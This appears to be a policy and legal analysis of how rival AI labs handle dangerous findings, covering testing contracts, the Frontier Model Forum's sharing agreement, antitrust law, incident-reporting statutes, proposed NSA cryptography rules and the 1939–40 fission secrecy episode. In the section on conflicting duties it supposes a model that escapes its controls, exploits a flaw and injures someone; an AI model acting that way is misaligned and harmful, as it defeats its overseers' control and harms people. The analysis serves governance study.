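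The contract can set out steps for this in advance. The tester would repeat the result, then tell a named person at the other company within a day or so. The model's owner would have a fixed time to reproduce the problem and answer in writing, which would also give it a record of having taken the warning seriously. If the two still disagreed, either could go to a named government office without breaching confidentiality. The contract needs further terms for dangers to third parties. If the test produced a way to break widely used encryption, for example, repairing the model would not protect anyone who relies on that encryption, so the companies would have to agree on whom to tell and when to publish.

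Finally, the contract should require notice before either side ends it. Otherwise, a company could cut off access halfway through a test that was going badly. The confidentiality terms should stay in force after the contract ends.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Sharing information is easier for labs than submitting to tests, because each lab chooses what to reveal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Only members could take part. The Forum's 2026 brief lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord,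 or any Chinese developer.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in AI models, such as a new jailbreak. The second is threats to the models, including who is trying to steal or tamper with them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

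A model's ability to break encryption would probably fit the third category. The mathematical method fits less clearly, since the weakness is in the encryption and not in an AI model. The permitted uses include evaluating models for security risks and finding and repairing security gaps in a member's own systems, which would suit a company that wanted to protect itself. But a member that learned of a rival's discovery could search for the same weakness and describe the search as an evaluation. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI shared the cryptographic findings through the Forum, but the example shows that a permitted-use clause can still allow a race between members.

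Most of the evidence about how members have used the agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum's brief in May credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gave no count of reports and no example of a flaw a member had fixed.

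Outsiders have had trouble learning more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of implementation and use unclear. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public and that outsiders cannot tell how, or whether, members would enforce it.

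In one reported use of the agreement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). This is a nearly ideal case for voluntary sharing because all three companies want to stop the same outsiders and reveal little by describing a suspicious account. A lab would reveal far more by warning its rivals that an unreleased model had broken a famous cryptosystem. The agreement permits such a warning but does not require one, because sharing is voluntary.

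### A coordinator between labs and defenders

Labs that warn only each other leave hospitals and banks unprotected. In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a wider system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A dual-use capability is one that can do both good and serious harm, such as finding flaws in software. Anyone who discovered one in a model would report the evidence to a coordinator, voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger, giving them as much time as possible to respond.

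*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also proposes that developers share information about risks with each other. A lab that learned of a new capability at another lab could then tighten its own safety rules before its models reached the same level.

A coordinator could be particularly useful to rivals that hold the same secret. If Anthropic and OpenAI each reported the same weakness, the coordinator would know that two labs had found it and could propose one embargo for both, without either company having to reveal its method to the other. Some information would still leak. If a lab that has found nothing is told it should stop studying elliptic curves, it can easily infer that another lab has found a weakness in them.

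The labs and the US government took some of these steps in 2026, when the companies reported to the NSA and the agency warned the operators of sensitive networks. But the core of the 2024 proposal is a standing coordinator with published rules on who must report, who receives the reports and how quickly. Accounts of the 2026 events describe private conversations between particular companies and officials and do not mention such a coordinator.

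The Forum has not taken on that role either. In May 2026, it still described sharing information with governments as something to explore. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), a set of slides from a Forum talk that month, states that the Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting is practical, because companies would share less with each other if every exchange could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. But a member that hears about a danger through the Forum may have no agreed way to warn the people exposed to it.

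## Antitrust law and legal duties to disclose

Antitrust law limits what rival labs may agree to in a secrecy contract, even when their reasons are good. Other laws require a company to report certain facts even if it has promised to keep them secret, and a few let the government forbid publication.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages and an injunction to end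 the alleged agreement.

These plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, whereas antitrust plaintiffs often have to infer a secret one from prices or leaked emails. On the morning of September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. Within about an hour, according to the complaint, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

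The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They cite the safety talks between the three companies as well, which OpenAI confirmed in September. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker, since it seems to depend mostly on Musk's post.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Public statements are easy to prove, but the ones in this case are vague. "Dario is right," for example, does not specify how much a company will slow down, for how long, or what happens if another company speeds up.

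Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between labs, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's remark shows the companies knew the legal risk and that Altman's shows they went ahead anyway. But a company that had not yet agreed to anything would also ask whether it was allowed to. Seeing such a remark used as evidence, a careful company might conclude that it is safer not to ask for permission in public.

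Prices have not risen, so the plaintiffs need another theory of loss. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as the current model, and that the same monthly fee buys less if the companies slow development together. They concede that no product has been affected yet. Models take months to develop, and the alleged agreement was six days old when they sued.

According to Levine's account of the case, last updated on October 3, the companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference was set for December 23. The court had not yet certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim against Microsoft in a separate suit by ChatGPT users. That claim concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing,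 so its dismissal is weak evidence of how Buist will end.

### What a Section 1 claim requires

A plaintiff must prove that two or more independent companies made an agreement, that it restrained trade unreasonably, and that it affected interstate or foreign commerce. Customers who want damages must also show that the lost competition cost them money.

Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", whose steps the Supreme Court described in Ohio v. American Express (2018). First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in a market. The defendant must then show that the agreement also has a benefit to competition that justifies it. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

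Competitors can legally act alike if they have not agreed to do so. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have decided independently that entering was unprofitable. For the same reason, two labs can legally and independently withhold a dangerous finding, even when each knows what the other is withholding.

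An agreement doesn't have to be signed to fall under antitrust law. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose certain terms on other cinemas. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other. An essay that invites named competitors to slow down resembles that letter in that each competitor can see which others were asked.

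Twombly and Interstate Circuit suggest asking whether each lab would have acted as it did if it expected its rivals to carry on as before. If so, its conduct looks independent. If slowing down made sense only because the others would slow down too, a court has more reason to infer a promise. In Buist, the plaintiffs first have to identify some conduct, because the companies may have publicly endorsed an idea without changing anything they did. Their case seems weakest on this point and on the missing injury.

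If the NSA asks each lab separately to pause its cryptography research, and each accepts for its own reasons, the labs have made no promises to each other. But if the labs told each other "we will pause if you do," they could not rely on the NSA's request alone as a defense. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not make a price-fixing scheme legal.

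### Three agreements a lab might consider

Suppose two labs find the same security flaw and agree to publish nothing until March 1, while software companies repair it. The agreement restricts only the date of publication, and only until March 1. Both labs can still compete on price, improve their models and sell security services, and customers benefit from the delay. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold the agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The labs would run a greater risk if they also promised to stop all work on cryptography, or agreed that neither would warn its own customers before the other did.

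In the second agreement, the same two labs discover a commercial advance, a training method that halves the cost of a model, and each promises never to publish it. Either could lawfully keep the method as a trade secret on its own, but the mutual promise removes the chance that one of them will publish it to attract researchers. Publication would help smaller competitors and eventually lower prices, and it poses no danger to the public that would justify the promise. A joint research project might need some confidentiality to work, but labs that made the discovery separately can't easily use that defence. If they also promised not to use the method, they would be suppressing a better product, which would be very hard to defend.

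Agreeing to delay a model release is the riskiest of these agreements for the labs, because it directly limits what customers can buy. Suppose ten million subscribers would each have valued a new model at an extra $2 a month, and two labs agree to postpone their releases by three months. The loss would be $60 million, and triple damages would be $180 million, though the $2 would be difficult to prove. Antitrust authorities have brought similar cases. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition in technology for cleaning diesel exhaust.

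Labs can reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing on a safety test instead of a release date. If both publish the same test and each decides for itself when its model is ready, they still compete to pass it sooner, which benefits customers. The draft testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar advantage, since its reported terms did not fix when either could release a model.

### The argument over a waiver

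The labs' case for a waiver starts from a real problem. A company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that do not, and it may not make the world any safer. If the companies could slow down together, none would lose its position, but their lawyers may forbid them from discussing how to do it. Amodei wanted the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

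Courts are unlikely to accept this argument under existing law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. The claim that racing makes AI unsafe resembles the engineers' claim about bidding, so labs that want to slow down together have good reason to seek a change in the law.

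Critics doubt the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want protection from competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and was preparing to go public.

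A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, and the companies would benefit from it even if their fears were sincere. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360 reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might let labs compare evidence of danger while each still decided alone what to release. An exemption for the slowdown itself would require someone outside the industry to set the limits, because otherwise the companies would be setting their own output. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

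Some safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues give the companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan. A favourable answer is reassuring, but private plaintiffs like those in Buist could still sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether current law can separate real safety cooperation from collusion. The law probably can for an embargo on disclosing a flaw, because the restriction is short and its purpose is easy to check, but the distinction would be hard to draw for a general slowdown.

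Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. A company can ask for a law or act alone without a promise from a rival, and the Buist plaintiffs say they do not object to either.

### Laws that require a company to report

The law may also require a lab to disclose information it would prefer to keep secret. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require developers of powerful models to report serious incidents. They identify such models partly by the number of calculations used in training. US securities rules also impose a disclosure duty on companies with publicly traded shares.

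| Rule | Who must report | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models, with revenue above $500 million | Safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
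| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US securities rules | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing |

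California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but his order could not repeal them. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

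None of the three AI laws clearly required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the cryptographic weaknesses. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include losing control of a model or having it stolen, if death or injury results, and finding a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography does not injure anyone. The European definition also depends on harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Act generally exempts research on models before they reach the European market. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A summary could mention a model's ability to break codes but would not need to explain the method.

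Users may never see a report even when the law requires it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a lab can tell officials about an accident without telling its competitors. This makes it easier for the lab to meet its legal duty while keeping a secrecy agreement.

### Whistleblowers and confidentiality clauses

SB 53 prohibits developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, but does not have to be right. Reports may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate.

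SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a mathematician who finds an attack on encryption may not qualify. It also does not protect someone who gives the story to a newspaper. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely mainly on the state's general labour law, which protects reports to a supervisor or public body about illegal or dangerous conduct. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when the danger to the public is imminent.

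Federal rules also prohibit a company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal trade secret law protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Two labs that agree to confidentiality therefore can't guarantee that their staff won't speak to the government, and a company whose employment contracts barred staff from doing so would risk breaking the law.

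### Investors and the FTC

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose to investors the material facts that the rules require and any others needed to keep its statements from misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the registration statement, the main document filed before a sale of shares, is false or incomplete, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

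Anthropic had already issued a prospectus when it was withholding its cryptographic finding. The mathematics may matter little to investors, but a government request to pause research could matter to them, as could evidence that unreleased models are much stronger than the public ones. A company can often describe such risks in general terms, but a half-truth is more dangerous. If a prospectus called the company's encryption secure when its researchers knew that some of it was weak, investors could complain that they were misled.

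The duty to report cybersecurity incidents within four business days would apply if a thief stole an unpublished attack method from a public company's computers and the theft was material, but not merely because the company's model had discovered the method. The US attorney general can delay the report if publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The FTC can obtain information that no statute requires a lab to volunteer. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A company cannot refuse such a demand because it has privately promised secrecy. It can ask the agency to narrow the demand, and the law generally protects the documents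 from public release. If two rival labs share a secret, an investigation of either one could therefore reveal it to officials.

### Laws that can compel silence

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the US government its clearest power to forbid publication. If a defence agency advises that publishing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant to keep it secret and grants no patent while the order lasts. An order runs for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An applicant who obeys can claim compensation, and one who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

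The government has used this power against cryptographers. In 1978, it imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests. But the power depends on a patent application, and a lab that has found a weakness in elliptic curves has little reason to file one. Officials also can't simply classify the lab's work, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it.

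This gap helps explain the rules that the NSA was reportedly considering in December 2026. Raphael Satter of Reuters broke the story on December 6, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The Reuters text, reproduced in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources who described three proposals. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.

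Besides passing a background check, people who receive a clearance normally sign a lasting agreement to protect classified information and to submit some of their writing for review before publication. Requiring clearances could therefore bring privately funded mathematics under rules designed for government secrets. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, and one of the sources said some of them might lose access to their own work.

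The NSA had shared the proposals with companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become binding, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Altman told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle "who sees what when". Binding federal rules would also ease the labs' antitrust problem, since each would be obeying the government instead of making a promise to its rivals.

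In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) defends the search for weaknesses much as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement, but adds two historical examples. The first is the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 and which would have let officials decrypt private communications using keys held by government agencies. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. The second is the NSA's secret influence over a flawed standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST later withdrew. This example is more relevant to a first-look rule, since the agency would learn of weaknesses before most of the people who could fix them.

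Delay is another drawback. One of the Reuters sources said that the existing pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field, assuming that Chinese labs are working on the same problems. One argument for the NSA's approach is that a first look might give the agency time to warn the operators of critical systems before a finding spreads. But the agency would have to pass the warning on, and the reported proposals set no deadline for that.

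Any rule that forbade researchers to publish their own mathematics would face a constitutional challenge. In New York Times v. United States (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden needed to justify a ban in advance. The government might have a stronger case for banning publication of an exact method for breaking widely used encryption, but it would still need legal authority for the ban and convincing evidence of the danger.

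### When two duties conflict

Suppose Lab A has promised Lab B to say nothing about a flaw until March. In January, one of Lab A's models escapes its controls, exploits the flaw and causes an injury that SB 53 requires the company to report. Lab A must still report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if further serious injury is imminent, because a private contract cannot override a statute. It can usually describe the incident and the harm without explaining how the model exploited the flaw. The contract should say that either lab may make reports required by law, and that it will warn the other first if the law allows, without delaying the report.

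An informal request from the NSA does not cancel a legal duty to report. If an official asked Lab A to tell nobody, its lawyers should ask for a written request that cites the law authorising it. If the NSA had no such authority, Lab A would still have to report, though it could ask the NSA and the state to arrange a secure way to do so. A valid federal secrecy order could override the state duty, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Lab A should then tell the state, if the order allows, that a federal order prevents a full report. It should also ask a court to resolve any remaining conflict before the reporting deadline.

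SEC rules forbid a company to include classified facts in a registration statement. The company instead files a statement from the relevant agency that the information is classified. This exception does not cover facts that are merely sensitive. A company that can neither disclose a material fact nor describe the risk fairly in general terms should postpone the sale of its shares.

Conflicts between countries' laws are harder to resolve because neither government has to accept the other's law as an excuse. A US order might forbid a lab from sending details of an incident to the EU's AI Office, which could still fine the lab for not reporting it. The lab can ask the US government for permission to send a limited report, or ask the US and the EU to exchange the information directly. If neither option works, the lab may have to break one of the two laws.

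## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946: a secrecy agreement that failed and one that held

In early 1939, no law stopped physicists from publishing what they learned about uranium, and no government had asked them not to. Rival groups in New York and Paris had to decide for themselves whether to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. They tried to agree on secrecy, but the attempt collapsed within about a week. In 1940, American physicists and journal editors reached an agreement that kept important papers out of print until after the war.

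### Szilard's fear of a chain reaction

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when hit by neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also released neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which keeps going only if at least one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another fission. The reaction can therefore lose half its neutrons if each fission releases two, and about 70 percent if each releases three and a half. Physicists needed to know how many neutrons fission released, if any.

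Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the main history of the campaign for secrecy, British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and his patents on his ideas made them suspect that he wanted money.

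When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he again asked for secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard wrote that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

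### The approach to Paris

Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) led a group in Paris that could do the same experiments as the group at Columbia. On February 2, Szilard wrote to warn him that fission might make bombs possible. He said that some physicists in America were discussing whether to withhold results, and that he would cable if they decided anything. He asked for Joliot's opinion but did not propose an agreement.

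Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission and asked for help for another refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group had good reason to think that Fermi would publish. When no cable came, they assumed that Szilard's friends had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery independently. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons on March 3, and Fermi's team confirmed them by a different method. Both teams sent papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller met with Fermi and argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

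Then they learned of the French paper, and Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would eventually have to join them, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. This argument was clever but probably wrong, because Joliot's group was making the same measurements and could manage without American manuscripts, and it would get the credit for publishing.

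Szilard's circle finally made a definite proposal on March 31. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled it to his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until the authors were sure that publication would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Submission to a journal would record who had found what and when, so nobody would lose priority by waiting.

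The proposal quickly won support. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed it and expected Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute to wait before publishing. A group in Washington under Merle Tuve also promised to withhold future papers. The plan now depended mainly on whether the physicists in Paris would agree to it.

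### Joliot's refusal

Joliot, Halban and their colleague Lew Kowarski replied on April 5 that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that the news agency Science Service had told the American press on February 24 about neutrons that Richard Roberts had observed in Tuve's group. Szilard cabled back that Roberts had seen only delayed neutrons, which escape some seconds after fission, and that this was harmless. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now. On April 7, his group sent Nature an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true number of about 2.5, and the journal printed it on April 22.

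Joliot explained his refusal in a letter of April 19. He wrote that he had been one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but that others were also working on the problem, and that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how fission might release energy. He supported an agreement in principle, but said that to be effective it would have to include every laboratory that might take up the question.

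Joliot called these his only reasons, but Weart describes others that his colleagues remembered later. Joliot believed in open science. The group feared that rivals who published would eclipse it, and that it would then have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. It also doubted that manuscripts could circulate among four countries without copies reaching Germany or the Soviet Union. These memories come from many years later, but they are plausible, because it is easier to tell a colleague that his proposal is late than to admit that you want to be first.

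A press error had probably made Joliot's group more afraid of losing credit. In March, Science Service reported that the French discovery confirmed what Roberts had already announced, although Roberts had seen a different and less important effect. The group had very likely read this report, according to Weart. They would have felt that they were losing priority because of an American news release while other Americans asked them to wait.

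Joliot was partly right that the secret was out. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a powerful bomb had come closer. But he overestimated his competition. Weart found that only Columbia was then doing a similar experiment, so the two groups alone might have been able to keep the number of neutrons secret, at least for a while.

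At Columbia, the physicist George Pegram made the final decision to publish. Szilard recalled being told that one reason was that Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber already knew Columbia's results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi could not tell a leak from permitted sharing because nobody had listed who was allowed to know.

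The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. German physicists might have alerted their government anyway, since they had discovered fission, but they would have had weaker evidence.

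### Trust, credit and membership

As far as Joliot's group knew, two Central European refugees loosely attached to Columbia's physics department were promoting the agreement. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the group that the Americans would keep their word. Fermi had written, but not about secrecy, and Szilard had spent two months on a warning that contained no commitment from anyone.

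Under the plan, a journal could protect a group's claim to a discovery by recording when the manuscript arrived, but a group that needed money in 1939 could not easily raise it on a discovery that nobody had heard of. The Americans had the same worry. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, wrote to the British physicist Paul Dirac that American scientists might suffer if they alone withheld their work. Szilard later proposed a fund to supplement the salaries of young physicists who gave up publishing before they had made their names.

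Membership was the hardest problem. Joliot wanted every capable laboratory to join, but some were in Germany, and the agreement was meant to keep results from Germany, so no such agreement could have met his condition in full. At most, Szilard could offer to slow the Germans down by making them do their own experiments, and he never put it to Joliot that way.

In July, Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense" if they did.

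### Withholding papers one at a time

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists kept publishing, and Szilard tried to persuade them one by one to stop.

Szilard began by withholding a paper of his own, on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon. He sent it to the Physical Review in February 1940 and asked the journal not to print it until he gave permission. He also used the paper to put pressure on Washington. Albert Einstein wrote a letter warning that Szilard would publish it if the government took no interest in the subject. Officials then asked Szilard to wait, but did not offer to regulate anyone else's papers. In April an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

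Fermi and Herbert Anderson had meanwhile measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily, without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after Pegram eventually took Szilard's side.

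Fermi's figure for carbon may have been the most valuable secret of all. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that Fermi's figure could have led them to a different approach. Keeping it out of the journals also kept it from the British. It could have helped them too, because they followed the French physicists who had fled to England and who also preferred deuterium.

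In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into a new element, later called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official policy existed, and Turner asked the Physical Review to delay publishing his. This method worked only if authors thought to consult Szilard.

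Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their discovery of neptunium, element 93, in the Physical Review on June 15. Neptunium forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays. Its formation was the first step in Turner's route to plutonium, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested that the paper gave away too much.

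The objectors were right about its importance, but other laboratories could have found neptunium, including one in Tokyo that no American committee could have stopped. On May 3, Nishina, Yasaki and colleagues (1940) had written from there that two radioactive forms of uranium decayed into element 93, though they had failed to detect the element itself.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, replaced Szilard's personal appeals with a procedure. He had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, and unlike Szilard, he sat on a committee of the National Research Council, part of the country's leading scientific academy. There he proposed that physicists control what American journals printed about fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official US government account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while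 Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Either way, the arrangement came too late to stop publication of the neptunium paper.

The council set up a Reference Committee for all subjects of military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to his colleagues and told the editor what they had decided. They let harmless papers through. According to the American Physical Society (APS), surviving documents include a referees' report that advised delaying a fission paper by George Placzek.

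Breit also told editors that he expected to publish the delayed papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Until then, a limited number of researchers could read the sensitive ones. Szilard had offered much the same terms to authors who waited in 1939, but now the offer came from an established body, and the journals had agreed to cooperate.

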